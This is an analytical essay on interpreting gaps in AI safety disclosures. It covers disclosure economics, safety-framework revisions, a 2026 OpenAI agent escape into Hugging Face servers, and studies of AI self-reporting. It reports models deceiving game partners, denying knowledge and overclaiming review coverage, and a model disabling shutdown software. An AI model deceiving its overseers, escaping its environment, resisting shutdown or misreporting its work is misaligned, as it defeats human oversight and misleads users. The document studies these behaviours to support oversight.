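Readers of safety reports rarely get the kind of feedback that worked. Jin and colleagues contrast cereal, which a buyer can taste, with the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, which a customer can't judge from the meal. An unpublished test of whether a model evades monitoring is more like the kitchen. If a regulator overrates a silent developer and nothing goes wrong, the regulator never discovers its mistake. If something does go wrong, it may happen a year later with a different model, and the regulator may still not learn what the developer knew when it stayed silent. In a rare exception, METR compared Anthropic's public and private statements about its research speed, and outsiders learned what the vaguer wording had obscured.

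A regulator has more time and expertise than a student in a laboratory, so it may start out more sceptical. But its task is harder, because it has to notice that a test is missing, whereas the students saw a blank space whenever a sender withheld something. AI systems increasingly read such documents too, and they may make different mistakes.

### Experiments in which unraveling occurred

Some earlier experiments came closer to the theory. Jin and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which sellers auctioned assets and decided whether to reveal their quality. The prices and quality of unrevealed assets both unraveled. In a 1999 experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers' reports also converged on full disclosure.

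These results show that people can learn to interpret silence correctly, at least in a market. Jin and colleagues caution that auctions introduce their own biases, which might also affect what sellers disclose. Another possible explanation for the results is that bidders who overpay soon lose money and know why. The learning may also be narrow. Li and Schipper found in 2018 that participants who had played a disclosure game with one set of possible values had trouble applying the lesson to a different set. A regulator that learned to distrust gaps in cybersecurity results might similarly fail to distrust gaps in results on biological weapons.

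### Salad dressing, films and restaurants

Evidence from real markets also suggests that many buyers don't infer what silence means. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets before and after a US law required nutrition labels. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones didn't, so a shopper could have guessed that an unlabelled dressing was high in fat. Yet the fattest dressings lost a significant share of the market once they had to carry labels, which suggests that many shoppers hadn't guessed. The law also made labels easier to compare, which may explain some of the change.

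Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that withheld films earned 10 to 30 percent more at the domestic box office than films shown to critics in advance, after accounting for quality and other differences. Withheld films tend to be worse than average, so audiences should have been wary of them. However, the studios chose which films to withhold and may have picked ones that would have sold well anyway.

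*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) examined voluntary hygiene grades in Maricopa County, Arizona, where only 58 percent of inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse inspections generally disclosed less often, but among restaurants with an A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that had only just earned it. The researchers think the best restaurants stayed silent to show that they didn't need to prove anything. A customer who assumed the worst of every silent restaurant would have avoided some of the cleanest restaurants in the county.

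The salad dressing case is probably the closest match to a missing safety test, because the information was cheap to provide and hard for buyers to discover. A famous developer might skip a routine test report for the same reason as a famous restaurant, though it would have a weaker excuse if a regulator had asked for the report.

### Can rivals make up for naive readers?

A well-known reply is that readers don't need to be sceptical if someone else has both the evidence and a reason to reveal it. In a 1986 paper, Milgrom and Roberts worked out when this is true.

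Suppose a naive regulator rates every silent developer at 50. A developer that scored 70 publishes its result, because 70 is better than 50. A developer that scored 30 stays silent, but a rival that knows the score and wants the developer to look bad publishes it. The regulator reaches the right answer both times without inferring anything from silence or knowing what either party wants.

The argument works for any number of parties, as long as for every mistake the regulator could make, someone can prove the truth and wants the regulator to know it. The developer corrects estimates that are too low, and the rival corrects those that are too high. Having many competitors isn't enough. If ten developers have all found the same weakness in their models and all want to avoid new rules, none of them will tell a naive regulator about the weakness.

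The rival must also have the evidence. Return to the earlier example in which a quarter of developers have no result, and suppose that a second reporter exposes each hidden result with probability q. A regulator that knows p and q should now use this version of the threshold equation:

p(μ − T) = (1 − p)(1 − q) × E[max(T − x, 0)]

With no second reporter, the threshold is 0.33, and 250 of every 1,000 developers successfully hide a result. If a second reporter exposes half of the hidden results (q = 1/2), the threshold rises to 0.39, because silence is less suspicious when nobody has contradicted it. About 290 developers then try to hide a result, but half are caught, so 145 succeed. Developers disclose slightly less on their own, but far fewer results stay hidden overall.

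A regulator that relies on a second reporter can overrate silent developers if that reporter stops talking. Suppose employees had been exposing half of the hidden results and then became too frightened to continue, but neither the regulator nor the developers adjusted. All 290 developers trying to hide their results would succeed. The silent developers would average 0.34, but the regulator would still rate them at 0.39.

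### Who could be the second reporter?

Rival laboratories have the clearest motive to expose each other, and they can test any publicly available model. Readers learned more from the dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena, in which a competitor's researchers took part, than they would have from either side alone. But rivals usually can't see each other's internal test results, and they may prefer to keep quiet about a danger that would lead to regulation of the whole industry.

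Outside evaluators such as METR can see much more if the developer gives them access. Their interests aren't directly opposed to the developer's, which makes them more credible than a rival, but they may soften their criticism to keep that access. They also need to know what to ask for.

Employees know most about which tests a company ran, but those who worry about safety may also depend on the company for their salary and shares. And employees who can't show the evidence can only make claims that readers can't check. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and they gave few details. Readers learned that some insiders were worried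 but not what they had seen. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's request that companies not retaliate against staff who go public "after other processes have failed."

### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In early October, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

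OpenAI explained the firings in general terms. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI also told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

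The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak said the company told him, without putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

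More details emerged later in October. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had apparently checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

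OpenAI and the researchers it fired have opposed interests and are both talking, yet outsiders still can't tell who is right. Milgrom and Roberts's argument requires each side to be able to prove what it knows, but the relevant messages and policies are mostly confidential, and some of the messages may no longer exist. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its specific reasons for the firings. That silence is only weak evidence against the company, because employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to discuss a dismissal. The researchers also chose which parts of their story to tell.

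The effect on the remaining staff depends less on who is right. If OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who follows the rules should have little to fear, but needs to know what the rules are. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Until it does, a cautious employee may avoid even permitted conversations. Speaking up now looks riskier, so under the cost model, insiders will save it for the most alarming results. A regulator might still hear about a model that tried to escape, but probably not about a mediocre score on a monitoring test.

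Insiders can fill gaps in what a company tells outsiders, though it may take a long time. On October 29, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. Constantin reports that the lawmakers, citing The New York Times, said two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers, and the lawmakers learned of them only after the break-in. Legal protection for whistleblowers might bring such warnings out sooner.

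The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to cut back its work with METR. That hasn't happened so far. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, who will work inside the company and publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay. These assessors can report a bad result without risking a job at OpenAI, but they may still need its employees to tell them where to look.

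## What do AI developers leave out, and how should the gaps be read?

Chinese developers publish safety results for very few of their models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, gives the main figures. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model.

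The companies may have tested some of the 813 models privately. An outsider can't tell which models nobody tested, which did badly, and which did well but had results the company saw no point in publishing.

### Two explanations for the same silence

Suppose first that a company publishes any result that is good enough, but often has no result. If quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the share of models without a published result is √p, where p is the probability that a company has no result for a given model. The observed share is 813/857, or about 0.95, so p is about 0.90. Under these assumptions, the companies had no result for about 771 models. They had results for the other 86 and published 44 of them, so the 42 they hid account for only about 5 percent of the 813 models without a published result.

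If the companies instead tested everything but publishing is costly, the share of silent senders is twice the disclosure cost c, so c is about 0.47. All 813 silences would then be strategic, because each time the company had a result and chose to keep it private.

Mixtures of the two explanations fit too:

| Probability of no evidence (p) | Disclosure cost (c) | Silent releases with no result | Silent releases with a hidden result |
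|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 771 | 42 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 428 | 385 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 813 |

Every row reproduces the observed silence rate exactly, but this is not evidence for either model, because adjusting p or c can always reproduce a single rate.

A cost of 0.47 means that publishing hurts a company as much as losing nearly half the scale in readers' opinion. Even a small expense can have this effect, because c is the cost relative to the reward for looking safe. If publishing takes $10,000 of staff time, and customers would pay only $21,000 more for the safest possible model than for the most dangerous one, c is about 0.48. Companies can therefore withhold as much when customers care little about safety as when publishing would reveal a valuable trade secret.

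Whichever explanation is right, a reader should think about the same of any one silent model. The best estimate of its quality falls from 0.50 before the reader noticed the silence to 0.49 if the companies rarely test, or to 0.47 if publishing is costly. The change is small in both cases because almost every company is silent.

The reason test results are missing matters a lot to a regulator deciding what to do. Making publication easier would achieve almost nothing if nobody tested the models, but if companies have unpublished results, the regulator could ask for them.

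### What would tell the explanations apart?

Records of which tests took place would help most to explain the gaps. If they showed that the companies had results for half of the releases, doubt about the evidence would account for only about 606 silent releases, and the other 207 would need another explanation.

Companies' own publications don't cover all the AI testing done in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes a formal registry system that includes security assessments of AI services. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese institute invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. So a p of 0.90 may be too high for recent releases. But Chinese regulators are also concerned with content they want to censor, so an official assessment may not cover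 the dangerous capabilities that outsiders ask about.

Published scores would also help distinguish between the two explanations. If the companies rarely test, we would expect them to publish any score above 0.49, including some mediocre ones. If publishing is expensive, we would expect them to publish only scores above 0.95. Several mediocre published scores would therefore count against the cost explanation, provided that readers could put different tests on a common scale.

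A third approach is to see whether companies disclose more when disclosure has fewer drawbacks for them. If a regulator offered to keep results confidential and the companies promptly handed over hundreds of them, the drawbacks of publishing had been the obstacle.

Retesting the silent models would do less to settle the question. Both explanations predict nearly the same spread of quality among them, except that about 5 percent would score above 0.95 if the companies rarely test, and none would if publishing is costly. But retesting would give the regulator the evidence it originally wanted about the models, without any need to interpret what their developers did or didn't publish. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes tests of DeepSeek's latest model by a Chinese AI safety group. The model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions,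 but it could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down.

All these figures depend on the assumption that quality is spread evenly. If the number of models instead rose in proportion to their quality, p would barely change, at 0.91, but c would fall to 0.32. The estimate of how often companies test therefore depends less on this assumption than the estimate of what publishing costs them does.

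The calculation also treats the 857 releases as separate decisions, although nine companies made them over almost six years. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* suggests that documentation depends heavily on company habits. Its researchers counted safety-related keywords in the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. A model's popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation in these counts, while the developer's identity mattered much more. Models from Meta and Google tended to have many keywords, and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to have few.

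If a company never publishes safety results, its silence about a particular model reflects the company's policy and provides almost no evidence about that model. An omission is more informative when the company usually publishes such results.

### American and European developers

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figures don't show whether Chinese companies are unusual. American developers also had conspicuous gaps in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

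Google and OpenAI had published such documents for earlier models, so readers had good reason to think the companies had test results. OpenAI's explanation would apply whether the results were good or bad, which makes its silence less suspicious. But OpenAI itself decided which of its models counted as frontier.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published substantial safety documents for their flagship models. The remaining gaps were narrower, such as the missing risk tiers for OpenAI's recent models, so readers can now ask about a particular missing result instead of a missing document.

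Across the wider industry, a model card is weak evidence of safety results. Of the 500 Hugging Face models examined, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Many of those fields named no test and gave only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content". A keyword count can't distinguish such a warning from a result, so the 75 percent of models with safety fields isn't comparable to the 3.6 percent in SemiAnalysis's review.

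The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, most of which concern matters other than safety tests, such as training data, computing power and how customers use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

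The fall partly reflects changes in the indicators and the companies assessed, so not all of it can be read as growing secrecy. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were entirely new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney also entered the index for the first time, and all four scored below average.

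Companies' willingness to take part is easier to compare. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves, down from 74 percent a year earlier. The researchers compiled reports on six of the others from public information. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37, so declining to take part can't by itself explain a drop as large as Mistral's.

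Regional averages hide large differences between companies. American companies on average scored somewhat higher than the others, but the two lowest scorers were also American. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both ahead of Mistral, the only European company in the index.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. In the unraveling argument, developers disclose to stand out from those that stay silent. If readers reward a company only for not being the worst, companies stop well short of full disclosure.

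No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its model. A model trained on the test questions can score well by memorizing the answers. Readers can't use this gap to rank the companies, since they all share it, but it is a reason to trust all of their capability scores a little less.

### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can also report safety test results from only before or only after it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argues in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that policymakers need both sets of results, because either one alone can mislead them.

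Suppose two models each help with 5 percent of dangerous requests with safeguards, but without them one would help with 6 percent and the other with 80 percent. If the developers publish only the 5 percent figure, readers can't tell that the second model would be far more dangerous if someone stole it or found a way around its refusals. The risk is greater if a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because users can then retrain the model to stop refusing.

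The result from before safeguards can mislead too. A regulator that saw only the 80 percent might block a model whose safeguards work well. It might also treat that model the same as one that scored 80 percent before safeguards and still scores 60 percent after them.

If a developer publishes only the test result for a model with safeguards, a sceptical reader should suspect that the result without them was worse. A developer whose model could hardly help with dangerous requests even without safeguards would want to say so, because that is more reassuring than a safeguard that might fail. The inference is weaker if the developer never tested the model without safeguards. According to the FAR.AI paper, companies rarely evaluate both versions, so often there will be no such result to publish.

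Publishing the earlier result is also risky because it shows criminals which model is most worth stealing. FAR.AI therefore recommends that companies disclose both results to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum standard for public reports. FAR.AI also found that companies' test methods weren't standardised and that their reported results were often too vague to guide policy. Even two published figures may not be comparable if the developer changed the test between them.

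### Why a promise makes silence more telling

When a developer promises to run a test, readers have reason to believe that a result exists. In the uniform model with p at 0.90, a reader rates a silent developer's AI system at 0.49. If the developer has promised to test every system and the reader thinks there is a 95 percent chance that it did, p is 0.05 and the rating falls to 0.18. About 78 percent of silent developers in that position would be hiding a result.

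The rest would have broken their promise. A regulator can use that to judge how far to trust the companies' other promises, though it isn't direct evidence of how dangerous their models are.

The promise has to be specific to have this effect. Suppose a developer says it will run tests "as appropriate", and readers think there is a 50% chance that it ran them. The estimate after silence is then 0.41, much closer to what it would have been with no promise. A developer that expects embarrassing results therefore has a reason to keep its promises vague.

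Many promises are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. The researchers often could not predict from a framework what a company would do, or say how anyone would check whether it had kept its commitments.

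These scores measure developers against industries with decades of practice, so low marks are unsurprising. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A developer that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent. Some developers have therefore made firmer commitments than their competitors, although Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, not what they did.

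### Promises that change without notice

Developers also revise their frameworks. If a company quietly drops a promise to run a test, a reader who remembers the old version will misinterpret the missing result.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks, and the accompanying changelogs and announcements. He then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what would trigger action or how binding the commitment was. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's account of the revision.

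How many changes count as left out depends on how much detail the reader needs. The eight pairs with a developer's account of what changed contained 392 material changes. Under the strict standard, the account must make clear that a commitment changed and in which direction, and 252 changes (64 percent) failed. Under the lenient standard, the account only has to mention the general class of commitment, and 118 changes (30 percent) failed. For the 134 changes (34 percent) that failed only the strict standard, readers knew roughly where to look but had to find the change themselves.

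The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so Zhu leaves them out of both rates. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

Google DeepMind had set a danger threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research from 2020–2024 rates. The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but removed the figure and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. It did not mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

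Developers announced changes that strengthened a commitment more often than changes that weakened one:

| Type of change | Material changes | Silent under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| New commitment | 151 | 94 (62%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |

The difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs. If direction had no effect, at least seven pairs would show it by chance only about one time in 28. But several pairs involve the same company, and one developer's habits can affect many changes at once, so the evidence is only suggestive.

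Zhu also found that 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and when those are included, slightly under half of all material changes weakened commitments. These counts don't show whether the new commitments were as important as the ones developers weakened.

A Claude model coded all 710 commitments in the study. Zhu then checked many of its decisions, including every row where later AI runs disagreed with his. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. No person coded any of the commitments independently of Zhu, who had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, but nothing in the results suggests that the models favoured it.

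The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. Their agreement on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly fell below a standard threshold for even tentative conclusions. Only the strict rate depends on this distinction, so the lenient rate of 30 percent is the safer figure. When Zhu counts whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

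Zhu considers an innocent explanation based on Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Specialists in a large organisation see only their own part of the work, so the people writing a changelog list the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest. This would explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. Zhu thinks that pattern fits organisations that advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. He doesn't infer any intent to mislead, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about their new measures.

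The difference between 70 and 52 percent is of little use to a reader who has found an unannounced change. Weakenings made up 48 percent of all material changes in the eight pairs and 52 percent of the unannounced ones, so learning that a developer didn't announce a change hardly affects the chance that it was a weakening. The larger problem is that most readers never find the unannounced changes.

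Unlike a missing test result, a silent revision is usually visible to anyone who compares the old and new texts. Of the seven developers, only Anthropic makes the comparison easy by publishing redlines, which are copies with every edit marked. Zhu examined one redlined revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose left two unclear. Anthropic has redlined five of its seven revisions, but not the largest, in which 58 of 86 changes were silent under the strict standard.

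Readers can't compare versions of a framework when the old text is no longer available. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check that list against the old text. Developers also replaced nine files with altered text without changing the version label or web address. A regulator that wants to hold a developer to its promise to test therefore needs to save its own dated copy of the framework before the developer releases the model.

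## What does an omission show when an AI system reports on itself?

An AI system that leaves a mistake out of its report may not know that it made one, whereas a developer that leaves a test result out of a system card usually knows the result. In the theory's terms, the system often has nothing it could disclose, so the probability of no evidence, p, can be high even when the mistake is real.

An AI system's aims are also uncertain, and they may shift with the situation. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models play simple two-player games in which they chose a move and sent the other player a message about it. They did not instruct the models to deceive. Every model misstated its move in at least some versions of the games, and the models generally did so more often when they could benefit from it.

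Much of what an AI system reports about itself is hard to check, but its overseers can train it to report differently, which regulators can't do with companies.

### When the sender misses its own mistakes

Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does 100 tasks and makes a serious mistake in 40 of them. It notices only 10 of these mistakes and honestly reports all 10. Of the other 90 tasks, 30 also contain a mistake, so when a report admits no mistake, there is still a 33 percent chance that the agent made one. That chance would be 40 percent if the agent never admitted anything, so the user learns very little from the lack of an admission, even though the agent is completely honest.

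If the agent notices 36 of its 40 mistakes and reports them all, only 4 of the 64 tasks with no admission contain a mistake. The chance of a mistake in one of those tasks falls to 6 percent. Honesty is much more useful to the reader when the agent is good at spotting its own mistakes.

A user can't tell an unnoticed mistake from a hidden one by reading the report. Researchers sometimes can, by giving the system the information themselves or by comparing its report with a record of what it did.

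### Persuading a reader who can check some of the facts

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) took the first approach in *Verification Required*. In their game, MixTalk, one AI model (the sender) describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another (the receiver). The sender has 12 or 24 facts about the case. Only half of the facts can be checked, and the receiver loses points for each check. It can make at most two to four checks when there are 12 facts, or three to eight when there are 24. The receiver then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out, and earns more points for more accurate estimates.

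The sender earns points when the receiver is accurate about some facts and too generous about others. It pays a small cost for each fact it states and a penalty if a check exposes a lie. Five models played both roles:

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Left out as sender (12 facts) | Left out as sender (24 facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 | 8% | 50% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 | 9% | 54% |
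| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 | 17% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 | 52% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 | 52% | 60% |

The ratings summarize how each model did against the others, and the last two columns weight each fact by its importance to the sender.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. The first four models fit this pattern, with a correlation of about −0.9 between their two ratings. But GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, and including it brings the correlation close to zero. Five models are too few to settle the question.

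In the small version, the two weakest senders left out far more than the others. Gemini's omissions made receivers more pessimistic and sceptical, as the theory predicts. In the large version, however, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, as receivers, guessed close to the average for missing facts. These guesses weren't necessarily naive, since the sender may have left a fact out to avoid the cost of stating it.

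To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers reran the game under two other sets of rules with only one pair of models, Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver saw the true value of every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing and left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5 mini judged the cases most accurately with full checking and least accurately with none.

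### Warning others of a danger

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an informed agent would warn others and whether the others would believe the warning. Four AI agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room" where an agent loses a point. An agent alone with food earns two points, two agents sharing earn one each, and a larger group earns nothing. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone does. The researchers instruct every agent to maximize its score and tell the informed agent that its knowledge is secret, but they don't tell it to deceive anyone.

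Agents have an incentive to stay silent about the death room because an agent that enters it leaves more food for the rest. But the group does better if everyone avoids that room. It earns six points when two agents share one food room and the others have one each, compared with five when one agent enters the death room and the others each have food to themselves.

Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 games. The researchers counted silence as deception and classed the agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73 percent of games. The rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok usually withheld the information, while the two Claude models usually did something considerably worse, proposing the death room to another agent.

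Honest warnings often failed. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one other agent still entered it in 81 percent of games, compared with 95 percent of all other games. Agents that openly doubted an honest warning entered the room 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those that didn't. Since they had no reason to think anyone had inside information, they may have thought the warning was a trick to keep a food room free.

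In another version, the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without identifying that agent. This lowered p, because a silent agent might now be hiding something. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The informed agent was honest in 229 games, up from 79, and an agent entered the death room in only one of those games.

The number of games with outright false statements also rose, from one to 42. In 39 of these, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. In MixTalk, the sender switched from lying to omitting when the receiver could check its claims. In Four Bridges, nobody could check a claim before choosing a room, and some senders switched from omitting to lying once silence looked suspicious. So an overseer who asks a system a direct question also needs a way to check the answer.

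### Reports on finished work

Logs make it easier to check a system's account of its own actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each report with the log. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs.

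The researchers had also planted defects in the files:

| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 366 | – | 32% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 20% | 77% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 28% | 42% |
| Agent missed files and claimed full coverage | 409 | 53% | 58% |

When an agent admits no gap, a user learns very little about whether its review was complete. Agents admitted no gap in at most 988 runs. The review was complete in 366 of those, or 37 percent, compared with 32 percent of all runs.

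The agent could see its own record of the files it had opened when it wrote the report, so ignorance is a weaker excuse here than in many other cases, though the agent may have failed to consult that record. Telling agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents made reviews more complete, but when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading at least 83 percent of the time for every model tested.

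What an omission means also depends on the model. When Claude Opus 5 missed files, it either reported the gap or falsely claimed full coverage, and never left the gap unmentioned. Grok 4.6 left 66 percent of its gaps unmentioned and made false claims about 10 percent. A user who knew this would be much more suspicious when Grok said nothing about coverage than when it made a claim that sounded false.

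These rates don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The agents may also have recognized that they were being tested.

### Did the system know it had failed?

In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) tried explaining to a model what success meant. The model explored a text-adventure world on a limited budget and could end the game by declaring its quest complete, unreachable or still incomplete. Completing the quest ended the game automatically, so any declaration of completion was false.

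When the model didn't know what counted as completing the quest, 18 of 59 games ended in a false verdict, usually a claim that the quest was complete. The researcher then added a sentence to the instructions explaining that the model had to identify the target site with the right token, and that declaring the quest complete wouldn't complete it. With that sentence added, there were no false verdicts in 58 games on the same maps.

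This suggests that many of the false reports came from ignorance, since a model lying deliberately wouldn't have needed the explanation. But the same sentence also made clear that a false declaration would achieve nothing, which might have discouraged deliberate bluffs too. A cleaner test would explain the criterion without changing what the model could expect to gain from a false claim.

The number of games in which the model gave any verdict also fell, from 43 to 10. None of those ten verdicts was false, which would have had less than a 1 percent chance of happening if the model had given false verdicts as often as before. The model also tried to identify the target in 42 games, up from 4, though it never succeeded. The explanation therefore seems to have improved the model's reports and made it work harder, at least for this model in this game.

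An earlier version of the game had no "incomplete" option. On four identical maps, 38 of 40 games in that version ended with a claim that the quest was complete or unreachable, compared with 7 of 40 in the version with the option. The model chose the new option in 28 games. Other conditions may have changed between the two versions, but the result suggests that some admissions are missing simply because the report has no place for them.

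Chance events during training can also change how often a system admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had learned to acknowledge failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles and trained 20 copies of it with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The copies solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures. In another set of runs, the admission rate ranged from 19 to 85 percent when the only change was how the computer grouped, and therefore rounded, its calculations.

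Suppose two versions of an AI system each fail 60 percent of puzzles and never report a failure that didn't happen. One admits 26 percent of its failures, so its answers without an admission are wrong 53 percent of the time. The other admits 90 percent, so its answers without an admission are wrong 13 percent of the time. Both would get the same score on a puzzle test, so a user would need to know their admission rates to interpret their silence.

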